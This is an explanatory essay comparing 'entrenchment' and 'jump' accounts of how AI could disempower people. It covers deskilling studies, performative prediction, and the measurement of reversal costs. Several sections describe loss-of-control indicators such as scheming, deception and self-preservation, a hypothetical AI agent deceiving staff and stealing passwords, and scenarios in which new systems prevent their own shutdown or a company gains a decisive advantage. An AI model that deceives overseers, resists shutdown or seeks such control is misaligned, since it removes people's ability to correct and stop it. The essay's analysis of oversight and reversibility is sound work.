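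Incidents can change the incentives for several companies at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed managing, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). A binding agreement would deal with the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. So far, the companies have made only voluntary commitments, which the same pressure could lead them to abandon.

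AI companies also have money to spend on politics. Leading the Future, a US political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But in February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. Industry money is therefore funding both sides, though the side that wants fewer rules started with more.

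Lawmakers have also both added and delayed restrictions on AI. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028, but has also banned AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Lobbying may have influenced the delay, but a government might also postpone rules because companies and regulators aren't ready.

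Users can also resist the removal of AI. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many people protested, and some described the older model as a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, but removed it again in February 2026 despite further protests. Users' attachment to the model thus delayed its removal by about six months. These users could switch to another model, so the episode doesn't show how people would react to losing AI altogether.

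### Answers for the four areas

The last column of the table covers whether each change would outlast the AI use that caused it. Most of the table's gaps are in this column because almost all the studies measured what happens while people are using AI.

| Area | Does AI change the surroundings? | Does the change favour more AI? | Would it persist without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and judgement | Yes. AI text is on about a quarter of web pages and in most new open-access biomedical papers. | Sometimes. Older models preferred AI-written text, but AI text can also make later models worse. | Mostly not known. "Delve" faded from speech, while other words have lasted so far. |
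| Work | Yes at some software companies, but only slowly across the economy. | Probably, where AI writes more code than staff can maintain. Elsewhere, not known. | Not known. A lasting shortage of trained beginners would be the hardest change to reverse. |
| Money and infrastructure | Yes, on a very large scale. | Yes. Existing data centres are cheap to keep running, although shortages slow new ones. | For a few years in the case of chips. Power stations last decades but can serve other users. |
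| Competition and politics | Yes. Competition has changed company policies, and AI money has entered politics. | Mixed. Anthropic weakened a pledge, but both leading companies later paused some work. | Not known for laws. Companies can reverse their own policies quickly. |

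## How such changes could be detected

To find out which changes would last without AI, researchers have to take it away or compare its users with people who never had it. The cleanest test uses a single AI system in a simulation, where researchers control everything around it.

### AI systems that change their own inputs

A program that learns to predict car crashes from summer data will make mistakes in winter, because its training data contained no snow. A change over time in the data a system receives is called distributional shift. The program didn't cause this shift, but it can cause others. If it warns drivers of a collision and they brake in time, the predicted crash doesn't happen, and the program's future data will contain fewer crashes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift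 for changes that a learning system's outputs cause in its own inputs.

A collision warning is meant to cause a shift toward fewer crashes. The same kind of shift is more worrying in a news recommender whose designers reward it for predicting clicks. It can raise its score by learning what readers like, but also by making readers easier to predict, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. Krueger and his co-authors built two very simple tests, which they call unit tests, to show whether a learning system raises its score in this unintended way.

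In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero then has an average squared error of 2 per round. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the second. Doing this makes the current round worse and later rounds better, so a learner that optimizes only for the current round should never do it.

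The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. Constant cooperation earns 0 points per round, while constant defection loses half a point. The designers want the learner to maximise only its present reward, so cooperation counts as a failure.

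Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. Many failed when combined with population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to have improved its own future conditions scored well, so the training procedure copied it, even though each learner's goal had not changed. Larger populations and more frequent copying made failure more common.

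An algorithm can also fail without any copying. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in those three. A learner that is cooperating now usually cooperated in the previous round too, so its cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards.

A method called context swapping reduced these failures by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its investment. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level, although learners in one setting still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

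Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Some shift was therefore certain, and the experiment tested whether the training method would increase it. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, so testing a weak system could miss a shift that a stronger version would cause.

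These learners were tiny, so their results are a poor guide to how language models from 2025 or 2026 behave, but the experimental design is more useful. A developer could train one copy of a chatbot on ratings of single replies and another on how often users return over a month. The users could be simulated people who become less confident whenever the chatbot makes a decision for them. If only the chatbot trained on monthly returns learned to take over their decisions, the training method would be the cause.

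Evidence of such an incentive already exists. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A preference model, which developers use to score a chatbot's replies during training, also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, even though it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. These findings show that ratings can reward risky replies, but only a unit test could show whether a chatbot trained on those ratings learns to make its users more dependent.

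### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route until so many drivers take it that it becomes congested.

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which distinguishes performatively stable models from performatively optimal ones. A stable model fits the data that appear once it is in use at least as well as any other model would. An optimal model has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. A model can have either property without the other.

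Suppose a news app estimates how likely a reader is to click on a political story, and shows more such stories when its estimate is higher. Seeing them makes the reader more interested:

chance of a click = 0.2 + 0.5 × predicted chance

The app starts by predicting 0, and the reader clicks 20 percent of the time. After retraining, it predicts 20 percent and shows more politics, so the reader clicks 30 percent of the time. The next rounds bring 35 percent and 37.5 percent, and the process settles at 40 percent, where prediction and outcome agree. This final model is stable, with an average squared error of 0.24. If the app had kept predicting 0, its error would have been only 0.20, the lowest possible. That prediction is optimal but not stable, because anyone who checked the data would see that the reader clicks 20 percent of the time and would correct it. ("Optimal" refers only to accuracy.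 Neither model is necessarily good for the reader.)

Repeated retraining tends to produce a stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves this for a broad class of algorithms that keep learning during use, if their average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

This makes it hard to detect AI's influence by monitoring its accuracy. The app makes noticeable errors while it is changing the reader but looks perfect afterward. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable when the data it induces can't show that it is suboptimal. An earlier review of the field, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), points out that the available data generally provide no information about how a different model would perform after release.

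The company could get the missing information by choosing some readers at random and always showing them the original mix of stories. If those readers still click on 20 percent of political stories while everyone else clicks on 40 percent, the app has caused the difference. To learn whether the change lasts, the company would have to show the original mix to the readers it had already influenced. A return to 20 percent within a week would mean the change depended on the app, while a rate near 40 percent a year later would be strong evidence that it lasts.

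### Endoscopists without their AI

In a withdrawal test, AI is removed from a setting, on purpose or by accident, and researchers observe whether the earlier state returns. A drop in performance on the day of removal shows only that the AI was helping. Suppose auditors find 30 errors in every 100 files before they get AI and 40 with it. After losing it, they have kept their skills if they find 30 again, but have lost some if they find only 24. The time they then need to get back to 30 measures how persistent the loss is.

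The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, when working without AI. The rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 percent of 648 examinations in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

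The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but AI may not have caused it. The examinations were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients may have differed. The detection rate may also have been falling anyway, and three months is too short to rule out a seasonal effect. The doctors were still using AI for other patients, so the study measured how well they worked without it on some days, not whether their skills would have recovered if the centres had removed it completely.

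In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did remove it. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. Because the Norwegian registry doesn't rely on laboratory results, the researchers counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
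|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its original rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case, AI would have reduced the doctors' skill, but the loss would not be entrenched.

The Polish and Norwegian studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI arrived were 0.69 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For experienced Norwegian doctors, the ratio after AI was removed was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate lies outside the Norwegian interval, but a ratio of 0.8 lies within both. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

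The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. On average, their examinations after the AI was removed took place about 17 months later than those before it was introduced, and ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and his co-authors acknowledge both problems. A better trial would include similar trainees who never used AI.

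### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and allowed it back in late April. Few withdrawal tests have affected so many people at once. Researchers compared the activity of developers in Italy and in countries without a ban on the code-sharing site GitHub. They subtracted the change elsewhere from the change in Italy, so that a shared holiday or a general slowdown would not look like an effect of the ban.

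*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported a sharp but brief disruption. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which found no overall fall in output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed more developers for longer and found a moderate fall.

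| Analysis | Developers | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 | Several days before and after the ban began | The chance of releasing software fell by about half for two working days among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, then recovered. |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and four after | Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days. |
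| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured output. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did any productive work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions. A developer who made four contributions a day instead of five would change only the second measure. The two studies also used different comparison countries.

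Italian developers could get around the ban too. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, both of which disguise a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis for only the first week, when they thought few people would have found a way around the ban. This check is less reassuring if people started evading the ban within days. Bonabi and colleagues had stronger evidence that developers did not just switch to GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, because the effects were similar for programming languages that Copilot did and did not support.

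In Bonabi's analysis, output fell most among the newest quarter of developers. It dropped by 15.2 percent during the ban and was still about 8.5 percent below its earlier level in the four weeks after it. Bonabi and colleagues suggest a lasting disruption to these developers' work. However, the evidence for the remaining gap is statistically weak, and ChatGPT was available again by then, so its absence can't directly explain the gap.

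The ban is also a poor test of entrenchment because ChatGPT had been public for only four months. In the earlier worked model, with its 24-month time constant, four months of use would complete only about 15 percent of the adaptation. Almost every developer in the study had learned to program without ChatGPT. The researchers also measured the 6.4 percent fall against weeks in which developers already had ChatGPT, so it may just have returned them to where they were in 2022. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would need to know how productive the same people were before they used AI.

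### People who refuse to work without AI

METR's early 2025 experiment, which found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20 percent, would be harder to repeat today. When METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, significantly more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the new data did not reliably measure AI's effect, and that the absence of these developers had probably made the speedup look smaller than it was.

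Suppose 60 developers work 10 percent faster with AI and 40 work 60 percent faster, so the true average is 30 percent. If half of the 40 refuse to give AI up, the average among the remaining 80 is 22.5 percent. If all 40 refuse, it is 10 percent. The measured benefit of AI could therefore shrink from year to year while people became more dependent on it.

Developers' refusals to work without AI are useful evidence. Researchers could offer developers different payments to spend a week without AI and record how many accept each one. If the payment developers typically required rose from £100 to £500 in a year when the AI had barely improved, something about them or their workplaces would have changed. That payment would reflect both AI's convenience and any loss of skill, so the researchers would also need to measure how well people worked during that week.

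### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Since withdrawal tests are disruptive, it would help to find warning signs in ordinary records. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, reviews several for ecosystems, the climate, financial markets and other systems that can change abruptly. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state. Near such a point, the forces that return the system to normal after a disturbance often weaken, so it recovers more slowly.

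Suppose a hospital records each week how far the share of diagnoses that doctors make without AI is from its usual level. If x is that deviation, a simple model is

x(t + 1) = ρx(t) + noise

where ρ (rho) is the fraction of a deviation that remains a week later. In this model, ρ is also the correlation between successive readings. The variance next week is ρ² times the variance this week plus the variance of the noise. Once the variance has settled, it is therefore

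variance of x = variance of the noise ÷ (1 − ρ²)

| ρ | Weeks until half a deviation has gone | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.26 |

If doctors relied on AI more during a flu outbreak, they would return to their old habits quickly at a correlation of ρ = 0.5, but at ρ = 0.9 much of the change would remain a month later. If both the correlation and the variance rose, an analyst would have reason to suspect that the hospital was close to a point where its doctors would not go back at all.

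The records on AI are usually too short. With 24 monthly readings, an estimate of ρ is typically off by about 0.15 to 0.2. To distinguish a ρ of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with reasonable confidence, an analyst would need about 126 readings from each period, which means more than ten years of monthly data before the change and more than ten years after it. Weekly data would shorten each period to about two and a half years, but developers would probably replace the AI several times in that time.

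AI use is also rising, and that trend alone can look like the warning sign. If the share of unaided diagnoses falls steadily from 90 to 50 percent, neighbouring readings will be similar because they lie on the same slope. The analyst therefore has to subtract the trend first. Subtracting a straight line may leave some of this false correlation in the data, but subtracting a very flexible curve may remove the real signal.

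Variance can also rise for unrelated reasons. If price changes and new releases disturb the hospital twice as strongly as before, the variance quadruples, even though the hospital recovers as quickly as ever. A rise in ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance by almost exactly the same factor. Watching many indicators at once adds further false alarms. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

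The most serious limitation is that a process can become entrenched without approaching a tipping point. A hospital's reversal cost might rise by the same amount every year until nobody would pay it. The hidden threshold in the earlier worked model would give no warning either, because nothing recovers more slowly as users pass it.

A more direct method is to measure how much work organizations get done during AI outages, which test dependence without anyone having to arrange an experiment. If an insurer handled 80 percent of its normal claims during a one-day outage last year and only 40 percent during a similar one this year, it has become more dependent, regardless of its statistics for ordinary weeks. But a company may put off difficult claims during an outage, so a day without AI will usually look easier than a month without it.

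### What to record

The most useful single figure is the reversal cost, but it is easy to confuse with the benefit of AI. Suppose a hospital diagnosed 100 patients a day before it adopted AI and diagnoses 150 with it. The extra 50 are the benefit of AI, and losing them is not part of the reversal cost. If the staff could now manage only 70 without AI and would need two years of steady improvement to get back to 100, the hospital would also lose about 11,000 diagnoses compared with its rate before AI. The reversal cost includes those diagnoses and the cost of retraining. The hospital should update this estimate every year, since a rising reversal cost with an unchanged AI system would be direct evidence of entrenchment.

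Such estimates are guesses unless someone tests them. Many organisations have a written plan for working without their computers, but the plan may rely on old contact details and staff who have since retired. A hospital could hide its diagnostic AI's output from staff for a day without warning them, keep the system running in the background to catch dangerous mistakes, and record how much of the normal work got done and how accurately. If the hospital always announced the date, it might bring in extra experienced doctors, and the test would then overstate how well its usual staff could work without the AI.

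Another useful measure is the share of AI decisions that people can still overrule, which may differ from the share they do overrule. If staff at a benefits office reverse 20 of 10,000 AI decisions in a month, the AI may be excellent or the staff may have stopped checking. To find out, the office could add 100 deliberately wrong recommendations in fictional cases. If staff notice 60 but can stop only 45 before the payment goes out, their effective control is 45 percent, even if the law gives them the right to overrule every decision.

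Dependence on chatbots is harder to observe because it happens in private. Sharma and colleagues made the largest attempt so far, examining 1.5 million Claude conversations for three risks: that a conversation would give users false beliefs, that users would hand moral judgements to the AI, and that they would let it make decisions or take actions that ought to express their own values. In some conversations, users asked dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged.

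The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe risks appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The AI, the kinds of people who submit ratings, or how much users trust AI may have changed.

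The study was not designed to measure entrenchment. It looked at conversations one at a time, so it couldn't follow a user whose requests for help rose from one a month in January to ten a day by June. It also mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. And it does not count a loss of skill as disempowering if people can still understand the world and act on their values, as when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That loss would matter for entrenchment, because the person couldn't go back to navigating by the stars if the GPS failed. With users' consent, a company could follow the same people for a year and ask them to make some comparable decisions without the chatbot.

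### Warning lists that watch the AI system

Most proposed warning systems look for dangerous behaviour by AI, and pay less attention to what people can still do without it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. It lists seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
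- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of unintended goals
- gradual drift in a system's behaviour

It also defines warning levels from 0, for normal operation with no indicators, to 5, for a fundamental failure of control.

This list could detect an AI that hides its mistakes or copies itself to another server. It would miss a country whose honest, obedient AI runs the railways after everyone who knew how to run them has retired. That country would remain at level 0, even though its reliance on AI would be far harder to reverse than that of a company that finds its AI agent deceiving staff and stealing passwords, switches it off, and returns to its old software the same afternoon. The company would have the higher warning level.

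Both kinds of information matter under the institute's definition of loss of control, in which a system exceeds its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. An operator's ability to do these things depends partly on fallbacks and trained staff, which none of the seven indicators measures. The institute also expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI gains influence over social, economic and other decisions. Adding reversal costs and tested fallbacks to the list would make it better suited to detecting a gradual loss.

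### When AI alters the instruments

AI may also change the tools used to measure its effects. Suppose a government asks office workers every year whether they could do their jobs without AI. In the first year, 60 percent of workers would say yes, but chatbots fill in 10 percent of the forms and mark yes on 90 percent of those, so the survey reports 63 percent. A few years later, only 50 percent of workers would say yes, but chatbots fill in half the forms, so the survey reports 70 percent. Dependence on AI appears to have fallen even though it has risen.

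The government could check this by interviewing a smaller random sample in person. The same problem can affect experiments, because participants who are supposed to work without AI may use it secretly. If many do, they will perform about as well as the group allowed to use AI, and the researchers may conclude that nobody depends on it.

A less obvious problem is that an AI judge may rate favourably the behaviour it is supposed to detect. Sharma and colleagues used automated analysis to protect users' privacy, and it would be impractical for people to read 1.5 million conversations anyway. But they also found that a preference model sometimes favours disempowering replies, which is a reason to be careful with any AI judge. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that AI leads has a similar weakness, because the company's own models made the ratings.

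If the company also updates its AI judge each year, a change in the results could come from the judge or from the conversations. Using the same model every year would remove that ambiguity, but it would preserve the model's biases, and the model might rate new kinds of conversation incorrectly. People should therefore also rate a random sample of the conversations.

Human standards can shift too. Someone who has used AI to write every birthday message for three years may see nothing worrying in a user who does the same. To detect this, researchers could mix old conversations with new ones, remove the dates, and ask people to rate them all. If raters in 2028 judge conversations from 2025 more leniently than raters did in 2025, their standards have changed. This comparison requires the original ratings, so researchers need to start collecting them before the standards shift.

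## Where the two accounts predict different things, and where they combine

In their strong forms, the jump account and the entrenchment account give different answers to six questions.

| Question | Jump account | Entrenchment account |
|---|---|---|
| How much warning do people get? | Two years at most, and perhaps none outside one laboratory | Decades of small signs, none of them alarming by itself |
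| Does weaker AI matter first? | Very little | Yes, because it already changes firms, schools and laws |
| Who gains influence? | One company, government or AI system | Many companies and AI systems, with nobody in charge |
| What if companies stop developing AI but keep selling it? | Takeoff stops | People keep losing skills and influence |
| What if everyone stops using AI? | Life soon returns to normal, if the jump hasn't happened yet | Much of the earlier state is gone |
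| Does harm need an AI that seeks power? | Usually, though an ambitious owner would do | No |

The clearest test would be for every company to stop training new models and keep selling the existing ones for five years. If the jump account is right, the danger would stop growing on the first day. If the entrenchment account is right, the danger would keep growing, because insurers would still be replacing claims handlers with existing models, training courses would still be closing, and these changes would be harder to reverse in the fifth year than in the first. Nobody has tried anything like this, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks.

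Warning time is a less reliable way to tell the two accounts apart than it seems, because gradual progress can also leave people very little of it. Christiano has long argued that capability will rise gradually. Yet he now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. (This is separate from the one-in-three chance he once gave a fast takeoff.) He puts the chance of an AI takeover next year at about 10 percent, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If only such a system could take over, the two estimates together imply that, should one exist within the year, it would have about a 30 percent chance of taking over in that time.

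The effects of weaker AI are also hard to interpret. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reports that by July 2026 AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, yet long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier and most people still lived much as they had before. Yudkowsky predicted that daily life would change little before a jump, but slow-moving institutions would produce the same pattern even if no jump followed.

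Evidence of AI that seeks power wouldn't refute the entrenchment account, in which such AI is unnecessary but possible. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say the July attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. The entrenchment account would gain support from a country where every AI system obeys its owner and people's share of income and decisions still shrinks year after year.

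### Predictions that decide nothing

Both accounts imply that benchmark scores will rise, AI will do more of the research, companies will build more data centres and more offices will use AI, so none of these developments is a reason to prefer one account to the other.

Even a dated forecast may provide only weak evidence about which account is right. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the economic modeller Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Suppose someone trusts the two men equally and takes Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, their trust should shift to 62 percent for Erdil's view and 38 percent for Kokotajlo's, a small change after two years of waiting. The lack of an explosion would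 be even weaker evidence for the entrenchment account, since AI might simply have stalled.

### Entrenchment first, then a jump

The two processes can also happen one after the other. In this imagined case, slow dependence removes the means of stopping a later jump:

1. In 2028, a country's ambulance service, card payments and power grid all switch to models from one company, which runs them in the same data centres as its research.
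2. By 2033, the old software has gone and the people who could work without AI have retired.
3. In 2035, the company's research models begin to improve one another very quickly. Ministers have the legal power to switch the data centres off.
4. Doing so would also stop the ambulances and the payments, so ministers ask for stronger evidence. By the time they get it, the new systems can prevent a shutdown.

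The ministers hesitate because dependence makes a halt more expensive. Suppose a runaway would cost £10 trillion and a halt would certainly prevent it. A £1 billion halt is worthwhile once the chance of a runaway reaches 0.01 percent. If dependence has raised the cost to £100 billion, the chance has to reach 1 percent. The ministers then need much stronger evidence, and a jump leaves them less time to collect it.

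OpenAI could pause training while its customers kept using its products, so dependence on AI services doesn't by itself prevent a halt to AI research. It does prevent one if the same chips run both the services and the research, or if the dangerous system itself provides an essential service, such as dispatching ambulances.

80,000 Hours considers a similar order of events quite likely. In its scenario, progress may slow after 2028 because computing power becomes harder to expand. AI's abilities remain too uneven for it to work by itself for long, but it earns enough to keep investors interested. In the 2030s someone removes the last obstacles, and the research feedback loop starts. Society has had more time to prepare, but the jump in capabilities happens in a world with more robots and possibly more conflict. Whether the extra decade helps depends on whether people used it to rehearse shutting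 AI down or became too dependent on AI to do so.

### A jump first

If a hostile system takes control within months of a jump, gradual disempowerment has no time to happen. But the developer might keep control and sell access to the system. 80,000 Hours describes an explosion that leaves a company with 300 million smarter-than-human AI workers in less than a year. They could step into existing jobs, so they would spread much faster than earlier technologies, which required new machines and buildings. Replacing staff could take three years instead of the thirty it might have taken otherwise. People might also hand over power deliberately. *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, describes a dispute over "Handoverism", about whether anyone can build superintelligence without giving it power.

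This faster round of entrenchment would probably be easier to reverse at first. Three years after the jump, most of the dismissed doctors and engineers would still be alive and remember their work, but after thirty years few would. Governments would therefore have a brief period when going back was still practical, although the new systems might be so useful that hardly anyone wanted to.

### A gradual takeoff with one winner

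Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. Such an advantage is a lead large enough to take over the world, whether or not the leader tries. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect many projects of similar strength, none able to dominate the others. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain such an advantage.

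Kokotajlo argues from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. He concludes that a 30-year lead has often been enough for world conquest since the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between 0.3 and 3 years, which technology projects quite often have.

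Kokotajlo then explains how a project could keep its lead without out-inventing everyone else combined. Each project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with. Spies might steal some of them, but Kokotajlo doubts that spying would become 10 to 100 times faster too. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries, because investors or a government could support it for years.

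In Kokotajlo's main scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", and a one-year lead narrows to six months. He compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, which requires progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast. At the 10 to 100 times he started with, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches his 30-year mark.

The other projects could unite against the leader, but Kokotajlo argues that AI research is harder to pool than trade because it depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. Even a successful coalition would itself be a single project with a decisive lead.

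In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later identified a more serious mistake himself. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world finds 100 important ideas a year, so that a 30-year lead is 3,000 ideas. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the world finds 3,000 ideas in three years, so a three-year lead becomes decisive, as he had argued. But a company that was three years ahead before the acceleration has only 300 secret ideas, and the world now finds that many in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company must increase its store of secrets tenfold.

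Kokotajlo compares two projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway. A car that starts three seconds ahead keeps that lead if each car relies only on its own engine, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly if 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both equally. The wind represents published research, so the more widely research is shared, the harder it is to keep a decisive lead.

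The review considerably weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Kokotajlo still thinks that short leads are common and could be decisive. He suggests that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when a multi-year takeoff begins would probably gain a decisive advantage. METR found that Anthropic was keeping its three strongest models internal. This shows that companies do withhold models, but not how far ahead it puts them.

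Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could capture that government through lobbying and activism. Entrenchment would make capture much easier, because a ministry that can't work without a company's AI would struggle to refuse the company anything. A modest lead in capability, combined with a government's deep dependence on the company's AI, could therefore concentrate power in a way that neither would alone.

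### Noah Smith on thresholds of usefulness

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that it matters much whether AI progress is explosive or steady. In about three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the present pace, though he has not ruled out an explosion. Naam, whose sceptical essay Smith published in September, estimates that the research loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

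Smith also argues that smooth progress can have abrupt effects. Firms ignore a technology until it becomes worth buying, then adopt it quickly. For example, a bookkeeper might charge £20 for a job that AI can do for £50. If AI's price falls by 30 percent a year, it is £35 after one year, £24.50 after two and about £17 after three. The price falls steadily, but in the third year nearly every customer suddenly has a reason to switch.

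Whether a whole economy changes this abruptly depends on how close together in time its occupations reach their thresholds. If thirty occupations reach theirs one a year, the change takes a generation, but if twenty of them do so within two years, the labour market could be in chaos. The same few models can learn many kinds of work, which is a reason to expect some occupations to reach their thresholds at around the same time.

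Smith cites *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020), a study of electricity in American factories that uses data from 1890 to 1940. It compares industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, both near hydroelectric plants and farther away. Distance mattered because early power lines couldn't carry electricity far at a reasonable cost. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity was already growing faster in the power-intensive industries by 1900. By 1920, it had grown about 10 percent faster than in the others.

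The study supports Smith about individual places but not about the whole country. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the effects were very fast where factories had access to hydropower but slow nationally. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from 10 percent in 1900 to 80 percent in 1930. Thirty years is slow compared with the explosions Smith wants people to worry less about. Using AI doesn't require a nearby source of hydropower, and a new model can reach every city on the day of its release. But permits, old software and cautious managers could keep adoption uneven in the same way.

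The study also found that within ten years of electricity's arrival, electricity-intensive industries near hydropower had more machinery and a smaller share of medium-skilled workers such as craftsmen. If AI has similar effects, then within a decade of adopting it, a workplace could lose the people it would need to go back to working without it, which would entrench its use.

### Why society might change slowly anyway

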